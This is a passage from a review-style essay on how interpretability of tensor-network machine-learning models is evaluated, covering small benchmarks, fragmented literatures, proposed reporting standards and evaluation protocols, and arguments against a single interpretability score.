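Instead, researchers often check whether an explanation agrees with what experts already believe. Pomarico and colleagues do this for Heschl's gyrus, part of the auditory cortex, citing studies that found less grey matter there in people with schizophrenia than in healthy people or people with bipolar disorder. Yet in their own analysis, the left Heschl's gyrus had the largest number of significant connections in the comparison between bipolar patients and controls. For schizophrenia, two frontal regions had the most. They describe the results as consistent with the literature because previous studies have linked all these regions to one disorder or both. So many regions have been linked to these disorders that almost any list of top-ranked regions would pass this check.

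### Small data sets and few models

Valverde and colleagues say that researchers still evaluate tensor-network classifiers largely on small data sets such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and rarely on modern large-scale benchmarks. Easy data sets make it hard to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. On MNIST, for example, both the MPO and the dense control were about 98% accurate, and a person can recognise a digit in a very rough pattern.

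Harder data sets cause a different problem if the model performs poorly. In the brain-scan study, the median chain recognised only 56% of patients with schizophrenia. An explanation of that model may describe its mistakes as much as the disorder.

The number of models matters as much as the size of the data set. SAEBench scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders, enough to show how its tests ranked different designs. Hamreras and colleagues trained five copies of each model, enough to detect the difference in purity between the MPO and the dense control, which was more than twice the standard deviation of either. But purity varied too much between copies for five to show whether bond dimension affects it. A shared collection of trained tensor networks would let researchers test a new measure on many models without training them all.

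### Separate literatures

Researchers in different fields study tensor networks for different reasons. Valverde and colleagues say realistic tests are lacking partly because physicists and mathematicians have historically often put formal understanding and elegant algorithms ahead of usable software and practical validation. They began their survey with 1,071 articles and kept 181. The application areas they name, from supervised learning to natural language processing, do not include interpretability.

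Work on interpretability is also spread over many venues. The film-review study appeared in *New Journal of Physics*, the cybersecurity study in *Neurocomputing*, the main paper on bilinear layers at a machine-learning conference, and the minimal canonical form at a theoretical computer science conference. Reviewers in these fields expect different kinds of evidence. For example, a theorem may be enough for a computer scientist but not for a doctor, who would want a trial.

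Reviews of the field reflect this separation. Valverde and colleagues discuss interpretability mainly through work on entropy, language, cybersecurity and exact Shapley values. Wang and colleagues, in the November 2026 revision of their survey, cite work on particle physics, MPO layers, graph data and surrogate models. The two discussions share only one study, the conversion of neural networks into chains by Pareja Monturiol and colleagues, and neither covers polynomial networks.

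Results can therefore go unnoticed. In the version of their paper available in September 2026, Hamreras and colleagues observe that a tree tensor network with repeated cores can represent a polynomial network exactly, and say that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had explicitly highlighted this in the literature. Dooms and colleagues had built their whole method on it in 2025, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used it again in May 2026. Researchers who do not know of each other's models are unlikely to converge on the same tests.

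### Proposals since April 2026

No interpretability benchmark designed for tensor networks appears to have come out between the review by Valverde and colleagues and early December 2026. Two publications from November 2026 could help researchers build one.

Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report how they split a dense tensor into indices, the order of the indices, the sizes of the cores and bonds, the graph, and the contraction method. They cite evidence that the shape of the cores and the order of the indices can each change the results considerably, so naming the type of network and its bond dimension is not enough. They also recommend comparing tensor networks with dense models and ordinary low-rank matrices, using the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation and data.

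These recommendations concern accuracy, efficiency and robustness, but they would also help with interpretability. An entropy is much easier to interpret if the paper gives the graph and the order of the features. The comparison with low-rank matrices would be especially useful for MPO layers, because these matrices also have internal features and singular values. Wang and colleagues add that researchers should find out which ideas from physics, including entanglement measures and gauge freedom, remain meaningful inside a neural network.

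*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a general protocol for evaluating interpretability methods:

1. Choose the model, layers and behaviour to explain, and set criteria for success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), single neurons and, if labels are available, supervised classifiers.
3. Apply the method to models trained with different random seeds and settings.
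4. Measure whether the explanations identify the right causes of an output, how completely they cover the behaviour, how stable they are, whether interventions confirm them and whether people understand them.
5. Report all five results, along with failures and unexplained behaviour.

Researchers could apply this protocol to MPO layers and polynomial networks almost unchanged. Hamreras and colleagues' experiment already includes several seeds and a dense control but lacks random directions and principal components, which would be easy to add. A native chain has no conventional layers, so researchers would have to agree on equivalents, such as random rotations at a bond. None of the seven measures in the table tests whether people understand the explanation, which the protocol requires.

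### The case against a single measure

Some researchers would say that the lack of a standard measure is not a problem. *Against Interpretability*, which Wetzel and colleagues discuss, argues that terms such as "interpretability" are too imprecise to identify what people are worried about. For example, exact conditional probabilities could help a doctor who wants to know why a model considers one patient high-risk, and tensor similarity could help an engineer who wants to know whether someone has tampered with the model. Averaging the two into one score would not help the doctor or the engineer.

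Even under Barceló and colleagues' purely mathematical definition, whether trees or linear models rank as more interpretable depends on the question asked. SAEBench deliberately keeps its eight scores separate. Tensor similarity is the most precisely defined of the newer measures, largely because its purpose is narrow. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that what makes two systems equal is a philosophical question, but they state three criteria and design a measure to meet them.

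A premature standard could also do harm. If the field had adopted purity, researchers might have spent years improving a score that an ordinary dense layer already beats. The risk is greater if people train models to do well on a measure, because training can exploit any gap between the measure and what it is meant to represent. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues hope that models can eventually be trained this way on their measure.

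However, these are arguments against a single number, and studies can be comparable without one. Compression researchers report accuracy, size and speed separately, and readers weigh them according to their needs. The results are comparable because different teams measure the same things on the same tasks.

Interpretability researchers could do this separately for each purpose. For anomaly detection, they could take a public set of normal records and alter one or two features in each of several hundred. Some changes would introduce a rare value, and others would combine two common values that almost never occur together, like a "yes" followed by a "no" in the two-question model. Each method's score would be the share of altered features it correctly identified. Researchers could run this test on a chain, a Bayesian network and an isolation forest with sampled Shapley values. Results on the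 rare combinations would show whether exact conditional probabilities are an advantage, because a method that checks features one at a time should miss those combinations. Finding out whether the answers help analysts would still require a study with analysts.
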